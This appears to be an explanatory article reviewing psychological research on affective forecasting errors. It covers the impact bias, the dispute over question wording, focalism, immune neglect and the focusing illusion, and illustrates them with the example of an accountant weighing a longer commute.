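# Affective forecasting errors and the gap between people's stated values and their satisfaction

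## What is an affective forecast, and what would show it to be wrong?

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel at a later time or after an event. People make such forecasts when they imagine life in a new city or wonder whether an operation will be worth the pain. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have recorded these predictions and compared them with how people felt after the event. Related research examines whether people act on their stated values, meaning what they say matters most in their lives, and whether doing so leaves them satisfied.

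Suppose an accountant who works a short walk from home says that family matters most to her. She accepts a job with a much better salary an hour's drive away, expecting to be happier. A year later she has more money and gets home after the children have eaten. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she predicted and what counts as the result.

### The parts of a forecast

In an early direct test, *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) asked people to predict how much they would like things such as ice cream, low-fat yogurt and music in the future. Over a week of repeated exposure, their tastes changed in ways they had not predicted. Most other early researchers recorded forecasts but never asked people later how they felt, so they could not show that any forecast was wrong. The social psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who began publishing on the subject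 together in the late 1990s, helped make this follow-up routine.

Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant (its valence), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People rarely get the valence wrong. In one experiment, college students competed for a hypothetical date, and the experimenters chose the winners at random. Other students predicted how they would feel after winning or losing. All of them expected to feel better after a win, and the winners did feel better than the losers. But the forecasters overestimated how strong the feelings would be, predicting a better mood after a win and a worse mood after a loss than the players reported.

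Wilson and Gilbert call this kind of error the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. They earlier called it the "durability bias" but dropped that name because a single later measurement cannot show that duration was the problem. If the accountant predicted great happiness at six months and reports only mild happiness, she may have been right about the first week but wrong about how fast the pleasure would fade, or the first week may have disappointed her too. Wilson and Gilbert think the difference seldom matters, since she overestimated the job's effect either way, but it matters more when estimating her total happiness over the six months.

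### Four kinds of utility

Economists call the goodness of an outcome its utility, but the word has had two meanings. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which they infer from what people choose. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that economics needs both ideas, and they distinguished further kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice. The accountant accepted the new job, so it had more decision utility for her than the old one. Predicted utility is how good she expected the job to feel, experienced utility is how good or bad it feels at the time, and remembered utility is how she judges it when she looks back.

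Economists had set experienced utility aside because they thought measuring it was impossible, and also unnecessary, since rational people who want to feel good will choose what makes them feel good. Kahneman and colleagues answer the claim that it is unnecessary with the example of a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An economist who watched only his choices would conclude that both served him equally well.

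People with working memories can make a similar error. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in the water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more, while the experimenter gradually raised the temperature by one degree. When the volunteers had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. People seem to judge a past episode by averaging its most intense moment with its final moments (the peak-end rule), and to give its length almost no weight (duration neglect). Among colonoscopy patients, overall ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at 0.03 with the procedure's length. These episodes were short and people sat through them passively, so the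 same rule may not describe how the accountant remembers her year in a new job.

To say that the volunteers chose badly, one needs a standard for the whole episode. Kahneman and colleagues build it from instant utility, the quality of feeling at each moment, with zero as neutral. They assume that adding a neutral stretch to an episode changes nothing, that better feeling at any moment never makes the whole worse, and that swapping one stretch for a better one always improves the whole. From these assumptions (and a technical one about continuity) they prove that one can rank episodes by their total utility:

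U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at moment t, the integral runs over the length of the episode, and v is a function that never falls as feeling improves and equals zero at neutral. If equal steps on the feeling scale mean equal differences in feeling, v can be omitted, and total experienced utility is the sum of feeling over time. The order of good and bad moments doesn't affect the total, and an extra half minute of discomfort can never improve it.

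Suppose the accountant's driving feels like −2 on average, and the two hours at home that it replaces felt like +3. She then loses five points in each of those two hours, or ten point-hours every working day. If she is awake for another 14 hours, the new salary and work would have to lift each of them by about 0.7 points for her to break even. She probably didn't calculate this, and may well have pictured the salary and the worst of the traffic without any clear picture of the other 14 hours.

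*Back to Kahneman*, a later critique, holds that the formula depends on two conditions that may be hard to meet: the measurement must capture every relevant aspect of feeling, and the episode must be independent of the others around it. A bad meeting can make the drive home feel worse, and most of the salary's benefit may come on holiday. Kahneman and colleagues deal with such spillovers by requiring the rating of each moment to reflect whatever came before it. This keeps the formula mathematically valid, but someone still has to decide which moments of her life belong to the job.

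They also write that the sum applies only where someone has already judged that feeling is a relevant standard for the outcome. If the accountant took the job to pay for her children's education, a low total would not by itself prove that she chose badly.

### Measuring satisfaction, feeling and values

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their own life. In its guidelines for national statistics offices, the OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommends the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Interviewers are to treat this as a request for a considered judgment rather than a question about current mood.

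Momentary affect means the feelings people report as they occur, usually when a phone or other device prompts them several times a day. Large surveys often ask instead how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday, again on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD advises against using these questions in samples of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. To study a single accountant, a researcher would want many prompts over many days.

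Her two kinds of answer could easily differ. She may think of her career and the new kitchen when asked about her life as a whole, and say 8. She may give a much lower number when a prompt reaches her just after she has parked.

Researchers measure people's stated values by asking them to rate or rank what is important to them. People's forecasts do not always reflect their answers. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, describes a study of students whose university was about to assign them to dormitories at random. When asked directly, the students said that a dormitory's social features mattered more than its physical ones. Yet when they predicted how happy they would be in each dormitory, they relied on the physical features, which differed more between buildings. The accountant may likewise have relied on salary because she could compare it more precisely than her evenings.

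### Three gaps

People often run together three different ways in which a life like hers can fail to line up.

The accountant says family comes first, but she has accepted a job that takes ten hours a week away from them, so there may be a gap between her stated values and her choice. Such a gap can exist without any prediction about feelings, and hers may be only apparent if the money is for the family. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave survey respondents a similar choice between a job paying $80,000 a year with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. They asked which job would give a happier life and which one the respondent would take. Some people gave different answers, and their expectations about their family's happiness helped to explain their choices. The accountant's case is simpler, because she chose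 the job she thought would make her happier.

A second possible gap is between the happiness she predicted and what she went on to feel. Only this gap is an affective forecasting error. She could make this error even if she had no view about what matters most in life, and she could avoid it while neglecting her family if she had correctly predicted how that would feel.

The last gap is between living by one's values and being satisfied. If she had turned the offer down, she would eat with her children every night, as she says she wants to, but she might still rate her life at 6 because she worries about the mortgage. The OECD recommends a separate question about how worthwhile people feel the things they do are, and its instructions explain "worthwhile" as contributing to goals the person values. Someone could score high on that question and low on satisfaction, and theorists of well-being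 disagree about which answer better indicates how well that person's life is going.

Research on commuting shows how easily evidence about one gap can be mistaken for evidence about another. Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, started from the standard economic argument that people accept a long commute only if better pay or housing makes up for it, so commuters should be as satisfied as everyone else. They compared each German worker's answers at different times over many years. Commuting an hour each way was associated with life satisfaction 0.20 points lower on a 0–10 scale than having no commute. When people commuted longer, they were also less satisfied with their spare time and jobs, and no more satisfied with their homes. Stutzer and Frey found no sign that gains to commuters' partners made up for these losses.

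Stutzer and Frey had no record of what commuters had predicted, so their study can't show whether commuters mispredict how the journey will feel. Some may have known how it would feel and accepted it for other reasons, and others may have had no better offer. Bettig and Lindlacher (2025), in *Involuntary Changes in Commuting Distances*, avoid the problem of choice by studying German employees whose firms had moved. Where the move lengthened the journey, life satisfaction fell by 3% on average. This is good evidence that distance does harm, but it doesn't test forecasting, because those employees never chose the distance. Kühne (2025), in *Take It Easy!*, also used firms' moves and found that the loss was about two and a half times as large for employees without flexible working arrangements.

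Researchers disagree to some extent about whether long commutes make people less satisfied. *Worse commute, better life?* uses data from the European Social Survey and reports that, among commuters, commute length is unrelated to pay, job satisfaction or overall well-being. The German studies seem to be better evidence because they track the same people as their commutes change. Still, we can't assume that the accountant is less satisfied just because she drives for two hours a day.

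### Forecast minus experience

The basic measure of a forecasting error is the forecast minus the experience, with both on the same scale. If the accountant predicted a life satisfaction of 8 and a year later reports 7, she overestimated by one point. Choosing a measure of the experience is difficult because it could be her feelings in the moment, her feelings as she recalls them, or her rating of her life as a whole.

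*What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) compared students' forecasts for a holiday with their feelings during it and their memories of it. Before the break, 41 students predicted how much they would enjoy themselves and how strongly they would feel a set of pleasant and unpleasant emotions. During the break, a handheld device asked them the same questions seven times a day about how they felt at that moment. They answered again from memory a few days after they returned and about four weeks after the break. The students both predicted and remembered more pleasant feeling, and more unpleasant feeling, than they had reported during the break. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people leave the dull stretches out of both the forecast and the memory.

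So the size of the error depends on what the forecast is compared with. The students had overestimated the intensity of their holiday, but by less when judged against their own recollections than against their responses to the prompts. A researcher who collected only recollections might have judged them good forecasters. Memory is also a poor independent check, because the students' expectations influenced what they later remembered, even after accounting for what they had felt during the trip. Yet memory was the only one of the three measures that independently predicted whether they wanted to take the same holiday again. This is modest evidence, because the study had 41 students and recorded whether they wanted to repeat the holiday, not whether they booked it, but it fits the cold-water experiment.

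The wording of the two questions has to match as well. Christophe and Hansenne (2021) report that Levine and colleagues found people overestimated their feelings only when researchers compared a forecast about a particular event with a later rating of feelings in general. Wilson and Gilbert dispute this result. If the accountant predicts how happy she will be about the job, and a researcher later asks how happy she is in general, the difference between her answers may come partly from the change in the question.

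To choose well, she needed to predict only which job would suit her better, not her exact score for either. Suppose she predicted 9 for the new job and 8 for the old, and would have rated them 7 and 6. Both predictions were two points too high, but she still chose correctly. Her absolute accuracy (how close the predicted level comes to the level experienced) was poor, but her relative accuracy (whether higher predictions go with higher experienced feelings) was fine. However, she experienced only one of the two outcomes, so nobody can observe her score for the other. In the dating experiment, chance decided who won, so the losers could show what the winners would have felt if they had lost. Nobody assigns careers at random, so for a choice like hers researchers have to rely on people who took the other path, or on accidents such as a firm's move.

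## How accurately do people predict their feelings?

### Tenure, breakups and dormitories

Much of the case that people are poor forecasters of their feelings goes back to *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). One of its studies looked at tenure decisions at the University of Texas at Austin, where assistant professors either get a permanent post (tenure) after some years on probation or don't. The study asked 33 assistant professors who were still waiting to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after either decision. Another 67 people from the same college, whose cases had been decided in the previous ten years, reported how happy they were. Of these, 47 had received tenure and 20 had not.

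Professors awaiting a tenure decision expected their happiness over the first five years to average 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. Those whose decision had come within the past five years reported averages of 5.24 with tenure and 4.71 without it. The expected difference was about two and a half points, but the reported difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. For years six to ten, the forecasts were close to what people reported. The professors expected to get over a rejection, but they seem to have overestimated how long it would take.

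The figure of 4.71 comes from only seven people. Their answers varied so much that a 95% confidence interval calculated from them alone runs from about 2.9 to 6.5, which includes the forecast of 3.42. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the variation in both groups for their own test and found a significant gap between forecast and report (p = 0.04). But they warn against concluding too much from the small difference between people with and without tenure.

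Their study of breakups was larger, with 532 students. Those who had never been through a breakup rated their current happiness at 5.27 and predicted that it would be 3.89 two months after one. The 36 students who had been through a breakup in the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42 on average. Single students predicted the effect of a new relationship much more accurately. They forecast 5.79, close to the 5.91 reported by students who had been in a relationship for up to six months.

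Both studies compare forecasts by one group with reports by another, and the groups may differ. Some students had probably ended the relationship themselves and were glad it was over. Professors who would have been most miserable without tenure may have worked hardest to get it, so those who missed out were the ones who minded least. Gilbert and colleagues raised both possibilities and ran a third study that followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate predicted that their happiness a month later would be 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner were about as happy as they had expected. The researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters for the follow-up. Across the three studies, the average error was substantial for bad events (an effect size of about 0.4, expressed as a correlation) and at most 0.12 for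 good events.

*Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003), the dormitory study mentioned earlier, had a stronger design because the university assigned housing by lottery. The students overestimated how happy they would be in the desirable dormitories and how unhappy they would be in the undesirable ones. Because of the lottery, this result can't be due to students who cared little about housing ending up in the worst buildings.

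### A dispute over what the question means

In the tenure, breakup and voting studies, forecasters imagined an event and predicted how happy they would be in general. People reporting their experience also rated their general happiness, but their question didn't mention the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people interpret the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take "In general, how happy will you feel?" to mean "How will you feel about losing?" Even a correct prediction of their feelings about losing would look exaggerated next to a later report of general happiness.

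They tested this idea on 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, the students predicted on a scale from 1 to 9 how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Half predicted their happiness in general, and half predicted their happiness with the result. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

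After Obama won, the wording of the question made a large difference. McCain's supporters who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, which is the usual finding. Those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory were just as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier about it than they had predicted. Forecasts correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result, and at 0.30 with later feelings in general. The 0.89 overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because it pools both camps and so partly reflects the unsurprising fact that Obama's supporters were happier about his victory than McCain's supporters were.

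A second experiment, with students awaiting an exam grade, gives a rough idea of how much of the error comes from misreading the question. In the usual format, students who went on to get a disappointing grade had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 and later reported 6.36. Other students first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, and were then less likely to read the general question as another one about the grade. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. The error fell by about two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63, and the remainder looks like real overestimation of the grade's effect on their happiness.

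On average, these students predicted their feelings about the grade fairly accurately. Those with disappointing grades predicted 4.34 and reported 4.04. Individual predictions were less accurate, with a correlation of only 0.31 between predicted and reported feelings. Levine and colleagues point out that a "lower grade than expected" could mean anything from a slightly worse mark to a fail.

Gilbert and colleagues answered an early version of this objection in 1998. They wrote that people who fail to realize how seldom they will think about an event are making a real mistake about the future. They attributed this mistake to focalism, which means thinking only about the predicted event and forgetting the rest of life that will surround it. Levine and colleagues agree that focalism exists, but they distinguish it from misreading the question. A person showing focalism understands the question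 and gets the answer wrong, whereas a person who misreads it may correctly answer a different question. When Levine and colleagues asked 99 students how they had understood a general question about an election, at least three-quarters said they had taken it to be about the result.

In a meta-analysis of 84 studies, people reliably overestimated their feelings only when researchers asked about feelings in general and asked some time after the event.

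Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected the meta-analysis. They wrote that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies by a faulty scheme, merged conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. In their view, the claim had no support once these errors were corrected. They also thought the experiments could be explained in other ways. For example, people who expect an event to affect them strongly may focus on it more and therefore read a general question as being about the event.

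*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) was a reply to Wilson and Gilbert. Students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question, which counts against the focalism explanation. Levine and colleagues also accused Wilson and Gilbert of recoding selected studies in the meta-analysis instead of stating a rule and applying it to every study. One disagreement was over the spring-break study by Wirtz and colleagues, in which students had overestimated both their pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Wilson and Gilbert treated the holiday as a good event for pleasant feelings and a bad event for unpleasant ones, but they didn't do the same for any other event.

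They also disagreed about how soon after an event people stop thinking about it. Some experiments had measured feelings after only about two minutes, and Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to class these as delayed. In reply, Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment with a newspaper story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Those who read the article averaged 4.33 straight afterwards, 3.41 after answering two questions about how it was written, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. The predictions were roughly right for how people felt straight after reading (the difference was not statistically significant), but about two points too high for how they felt a couple of minutes later.

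The results of the meta-analysis depend on whose coding one accepts. When researchers asked people how they felt about the event right after it happened, Levine and colleagues found an average error of −0.01 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. With Wilson and Gilbert's changes, it was 0.50. When researchers asked after a delay, the error was 0.37 in the original analysis and 0.53 with Wilson and Gilbert's exclusions. Each of these estimates is based on only seven studies. Under either coding, the error was larger when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay.

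The meta-analysis supports the claim that the question participants are asked affects the results, but it can't establish whether people accurately predict their feelings about an event. The experiments are better evidence because they changed the question and kept the event the same. They give good reason to think that misreading the question inflates the errors found in the classic studies. They don't show that misreading explains the whole error, and Levine and colleagues don't claim that it does.

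### How strongly and how often

People may correctly predict how they will feel about an event but still overestimate how happy or unhappy it will leave them overall. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) separated three forecasts that earlier studies had usually combined: how strongly people would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and how much it would affect their overall mood. They followed 643 students through an exam and 706 people through the 2016 US presidential election. The table shows forecast minus experience, so a positive number is an overestimate.

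| What people predicted | Exam grade | 2016 election |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of feeling about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| How often they would feel it | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on overall mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Feelings in general (the usual question) | 2.02 | 1.62 |

Most ratings ran from 1 to 9, but in the election study people gave frequency and mood as a share of the day, in steps of ten percentage points. An error of 1.37 there means they expected to feel happy, angry or scared about the result for about 14 percentage points more of the day than they did. On average, they predicted how strongly they would feel almost exactly. Their errors about mood grew from about 8 percentage points of the day in the week of the election to about 18 three weeks later.

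Two of the researchers had defended the accuracy of people's predictions in the earlier dispute, but these results partly support their opponents too. People overestimated the effect on their mood, even when asked explicitly about mood. The election sample left out more than 300 people who liked or disliked both possible outcomes, so the results apply to people with a clear preference.

If so, the accountant with the long commute could be right about how pleased she will feel when she looks at her new salary and still overestimate how often she will think about it. Which forecast she needs depends on the decision. Levine and colleagues argue that strength of feeling is often the better guide, and they cite a diary study of Americans before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, people's day-to-day emotions had returned to their earlier levels, yet they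 still felt intensely anxious, sad and angry when asked about the attacks. Their ordinary mood would have been a poor reason to skip precautions against another attack. Everyday mood matters more in choosing a job, because a job takes up most of the day whether or not the person is thinking about the salary.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

The results so far mostly concern absolute accuracy, but people choosing between options need relative accuracy. In the earlier example, the accountant overrated both jobs by two points and still chose the better one.

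In general, a forecast is the experienced feeling e plus an error b, and a person prefers option A to option B whenever

e(A) + b(A) > e(B) + b(B)

If people make equal errors in predicting how they will feel about options A and B, the errors cancel out, however large they are. If A is really the better option, people will choose wrongly only when they overrate B more than A by a margin larger than the real difference between the options.

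The breakup study shows how this could happen. A student might be at 4.5 on the 7-point scale while in a relationship and correctly expect to remain there if it continues. If she predicts 3.89 for life after a breakup, as the inexperienced students did, she will stay. If she would really have been at 5.42, like the students who had recently broken up, she ends up almost a full point lower by staying. The comparison is only illustrative, since those students may have had better reasons to leave than she does. But people in the early studies misjudged bad events far more than good ones, and unequal errors like these can reverse a choice.

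People can be right about which outcome will make them happier and still misjudge how much happier they will be. The professors correctly predicted that people with tenure would report more happiness than people without it, although the observed difference may have been due to chance. But they expected the difference in the first five years to be nearly five times as large as the one reported. That error matters to someone deciding how many weekends to give up for tenure, because the decision depends on how much happier tenure would make them.

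Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalyzed past studies in 2012 and concluded that forecasts that look inaccurate in absolute terms can look accurate in relative terms. According to Levine and colleagues, the average correlation between forecast and experience was 0.28 across 16 studies. Forecasts were therefore better than guessing, but accounted for only about 8% of the variation in what people later felt.

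A correlation between predicted and reported feelings across different people doesn't show whether any of them can tell which of two jobs would suit them better. Cheerful people tend to predict high scores and report high scores, which raises the correlation even if nobody has that ability. To test for it, researchers need many forecasts from the same person.

### Ordinary days

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, collected people's repeated forecasts of their own feelings. In the first study, 209 adults in Australia used a phone app for a week. Nine times a day, they rated how peaceful, relaxed, excited, enthusiastic, sad, dull, anxious and irritated they felt at that moment, on scales from 0 to 100. Each evening they predicted how they would feel overall the next day, then rated how they had felt that day. Before the week began, they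 also predicted how they would feel over the whole week.

The next-day forecasts were close. People overestimated their positive feelings by 3.3 points compared with the average of their answers during the day, and by 2.1 points compared with that evening's rating. They overestimated their negative feelings by 5.7 points compared with the daytime average, but those forecasts did not differ significantly from the evening rating. As in the spring-break study, forecasts were closer to what people remembered feeling than to what they reported at the time. People also expected more excitement and enthusiasm than they felt, but their forecasts of feeling relaxed and peaceful were about right or even too low.

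The weekly forecasts were much less accurate for negative feelings than for positive ones. On average, people predicted 39.7 for negative feelings in the coming week, but their momentary ratings averaged 23.7, so the forecast was 16 points, or about two-thirds, too high. The ratings people gave from memory at the end of the week were higher than their momentary ratings, but the forecast was still 8.1 points above them. For positive feelings, the weekly forecast was 3.3 points above the momentary average and did not differ significantly from what people remembered.

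Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate in everyday life and that "when errors occurred, they were small." For their second study, they defined "small" as under 5% of the scale, based on the size of the errors in their first. Their conclusion fits most of the next-day results, though the next-day error of 5.7 points is slightly above the cut-off. It doesn't fit the forecast of a week's bad feelings, where the 16-point error is more than three times the cut-off and large by the usual conventions (d = 0.89).

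The questions probably don't explain the weekly error. People forecast four emotions and later rated eight, but the result was the same when the researchers compared only the matching emotions. The question also didn't name an event that people could have mistaken for its subject, as Levine and colleagues think people did in the older studies. People may have pictured the week's most anxious hours and overlooked the many neutral ones, though the study didn't test this.

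The second study was about particular events. Each morning for two weeks, 69 students and alumni in the United States named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on scales from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They had overestimated negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated positive ones by 0.15. Both errors are under the 5% cut-off, which came to 0.25 points. However, negative feelings averaged only 1.71, so the events weren't very unpleasant. That average is 0.71 points above the bottom of the scale, and an error of 0.16 is more than a fifth of that distance. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large. The study included no pleasant events.

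Each person made many forecasts, and both studies found that people can tell, to some extent, which of their own days or events will be better. When someone predicted ten points more positive feeling than was usual for them, their momentary ratings the next day averaged 2.6 points above their usual level. When someone forecast that a dreaded event would feel one point more negative than usual, it felt about half a point more negative on average. Some of the shortfall is bound to come from things nobody could have foreseen the night before, or from noise in the ratings. Still, a person whose forecasts for two options differ only slightly has little reason to be confident about which will feel better.

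### Pleasures people underestimate

People sometimes predict too little feeling rather than too much. In Moeck and colleagues' second study, people found something they were dreading a little more enjoyable than they had expected. Moeck and colleagues also cite Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder's *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014) as evidence that people underestimate how positive they will feel when they interact with strangers. Epley and Schroeder asked some train and bus commuters to talk to a stranger and others to keep to themselves. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, but people who only predicted how each journey would feel expected the opposite. Anyone who followed these forecasts would choose the less pleasant journey, and people who always keep to themselves never get the experience that might correct the forecast.

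Lench and colleagues also mention a case in which people underestimated their reaction to an experience that included the smell of baking cookies. A written description leaves out such sensations, so the forecast may be too mild.

Studies of longer periods have found errors in both directions. Moeck and colleagues found two earlier studies in which people overestimated both their positive and negative feelings for the coming week, and one in which people underestimated both for the coming two weeks.

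Age may make a difference too. Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, compared 34 people over 65 with 34 students in the Chinese city of Shenyang. Participants read descriptions of ten pictures and predicted how pleasant or unpleasant they would find them, then saw the pictures a week later. The older adults enjoyed the pleasant ones more than they had predicted, and the students enjoyed them less. Neither group's forecasts for the unpleasant pictures were significantly off.

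If older people regularly underestimate pleasures, they may turn down outings or visits that they would have enjoyed. This study offers only weak support for that idea, because only five of the pictures were pleasant and looking at a picture for a few seconds is very different from spending an afternoon with friends. The size of the errors is also unclear, because Feng and Lu describe a 9-point scale but report estimated averages of around 15.

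## Why do the predictions go wrong?

Most of the errors researchers have found are overestimates. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, names two main causes: focalism, or thinking only about the predicted event, and immune neglect, or failing to foresee how well one will make sense of bad events and recover from them. People also misjudge how much a single feature, such as sunshine or salary, matters to a whole life, and they expect to keep wanting what they want now.

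### Forgetting the rest of the week

If focalism causes overestimates, reminding people of everything else they will be doing should make their forecasts milder. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with 88 football fans at two rival universities, Virginia and Virginia Tech, a month or two before their teams played each other. The fans predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 9, right after a win or a loss and on the days that followed. About half first filled in a "diary" that seemed to belong to a different study. They estimated how long they would spend on ten everyday activities on a day shortly after the game, then wrote down what they would be doing in each hour of that day.

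The diary did not significantly change fans' forecasts for the day of the game, but it made their forecasts for the next three days milder. Fans who had filled it in also expected to think about the game less, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in those later forecasts.

A milder forecast is more accurate only if the game has little effect. Two years later, Wilson and colleagues asked 263 fans at the same universities how happy they were on the Monday or Tuesday after each weekend. Their reported happiness did not depend reliably on whether their team had won. Some fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the weekend's game.

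In another study, 27 Virginia fans predicted how a win would affect their happiness, then reported how happy they were the day after Virginia won. Those who had not filled in the diary predicted they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness but reported being 0.14 below it, an error of 1.57 points. The diary group predicted 0.08 above and reported 0.54 below, an error of 0.62 points. With so few fans, the difference between those errors could be due to chance (p = 0.10), although a test for the specific pattern that Wilson and colleagues expected was significant.

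Levine and colleagues' objection about wording applies here too. The fans were predicting their happiness in general, and the hour-by-hour diary may have just stopped them from reading this as a question about the game. But the diary also lowered their estimates of how much they would think about the game, which is a hard question to misread.

Other activities could soften the effect of a game by distracting people from it or by producing feelings that offset it. To test which explanation was better, Wilson and colleagues asked people how they would feel after an imaginary space accident that killed several astronauts. Some people first filled in a diary of neutral activities such as cooking, which would distract them without cheering them up. The researchers concluded from this and a further experiment that distraction was the better explanation.

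### Getting over bad news

Focalism should affect forecasts about good and bad events alike, but the early studies found larger errors for bad ones. Gilbert and colleagues explained the difference with the psychological immune system, the mental processes that make bad feelings milder. A rejected applicant may decide that the firm was badly run anyway. People are mostly unaware of these processes, so they leave them out of their forecasts, an error called immune neglect. Because the processes work only on bad feelings, immune neglect can't explain why people overestimate the joy of winning.

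One of the 1998 experiments separates immune neglect from focalism. Participants received the same negative assessment of their personality from either a clinician or a computer. Those who got it from the computer were less upset, presumably because a machine's opinion is easier to dismiss. Other participants, who only predicted their reactions, expected to be equally upset in both cases. Focalism doesn't easily explain this result, because neither the bad news nor the rest of the day differed between the two cases.

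People try to change an outcome they dislike and start making peace with it only once they can't, so the option to change their minds might leave them less satisfied. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested this in *Decisions and Revisions* by running a photography course at Harvard in which each student made two prints and had to give one away. They told some students that the choice was final and others that they could swap the prints during the next few days.

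Students who couldn't swap the print they had kept grew fonder of it than students who could. The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had passed, but was by then only marginally significant. Only one student swapped. A separate group of students predicted how they would feel and expected that being able to swap would make no difference. The experiment was small, with 25 students reporting real feelings, and those who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully.

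Gilbert and Ebert dealt with that problem in a second experiment by announcing the rule after the choice. Students ranked nine art posters and chose between copies of the ones they had ranked third and fourth. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 places higher than before, while the rankings of those who could exchange it had hardly changed. Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions of the experiment to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. Two-thirds preferred the version that allowed exchanges, which had left people less satisfied.

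This preference isn't always a mistake. Gilbert and Ebert point out that a chance to reverse a decision is valuable when people know little about their options and could make a dreadful error, as with a job or a home. Suppose the accountant who is considering a long commute could return to her old job at any time in the first year. That would protect her if the new job were awful, but if it were merely ordinary, she might spend the year wondering whether to go back.

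### Sunshine and life satisfaction

People can also fall for the focusing illusion, which is giving a factor too much weight in judging a life simply because they are paying attention to that factor. The illusion resembles focalism but doesn't require a future event, and it can distort judgments about other people's lives or one's own life today.

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own lives overall and on 11 aspects, such as climate, social life and job prospects, on a scale from −5 to +5. The others predicted the ratings of a student at another of the universities who shared their values and interests.

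The students' ratings of their own lives differed by only 0.01 points between California and the Midwest, after adjustment for differences such as ethnicity. Yet students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied. Midwesterners predicted an advantage of 0.57 points, and Californians predicted 0.64.

The students were right that Californians like their weather more. Californians rated their overall climate 2.35 points higher than Midwesterners rated theirs, and Californian students had predicted almost exactly that difference (2.45). But the students wrongly expected this to raise Californians' satisfaction with life as a whole. Students rating someone in the other region also said climate mattered more to well-being than students rating someone in their own region did. When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for how satisfied the students expected people to be with the climate,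 the predicted Californian advantage in overall satisfaction was no longer significant. Adjusting for expected satisfaction with cultural opportunities had the same effect, but adjusting for job prospects or personal safety did not.

Schkade and Kahneman told half the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, but this did not change how important they said climate was. The illusion seems to have come instead from comparing two places, which directed their attention to climate.

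None of these students moved, and they were predicting the satisfaction of someone like themselves. Predictions about oneself may go wrong in other ways. In two experiments by Barkan, students planned whether to take a second gamble after winning or losing the first, then decided again once they knew the result. When deciding for themselves, they became more cautious than planned after a win and more willing to take risks after a loss. When deciding for a close friend, they shifted in the opposite direction, although in the second experiment only highly empathetic students did.

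### Money and mood

*Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) tested whether the focusing illusion affects beliefs about income. Working women reported how much of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and estimated how much time people in various circumstances typically spent in one. The table shows how much more time the worse-off group spent in a bad mood, in percentage points.

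| Groups compared | Predicted difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 and over $100,000 | 32.0 | 12.2 |
| No health insurance and excellent benefits | 30.5 | 4.5 |
| Close supervision at work and no close supervision | 42.1 | 17.4 |
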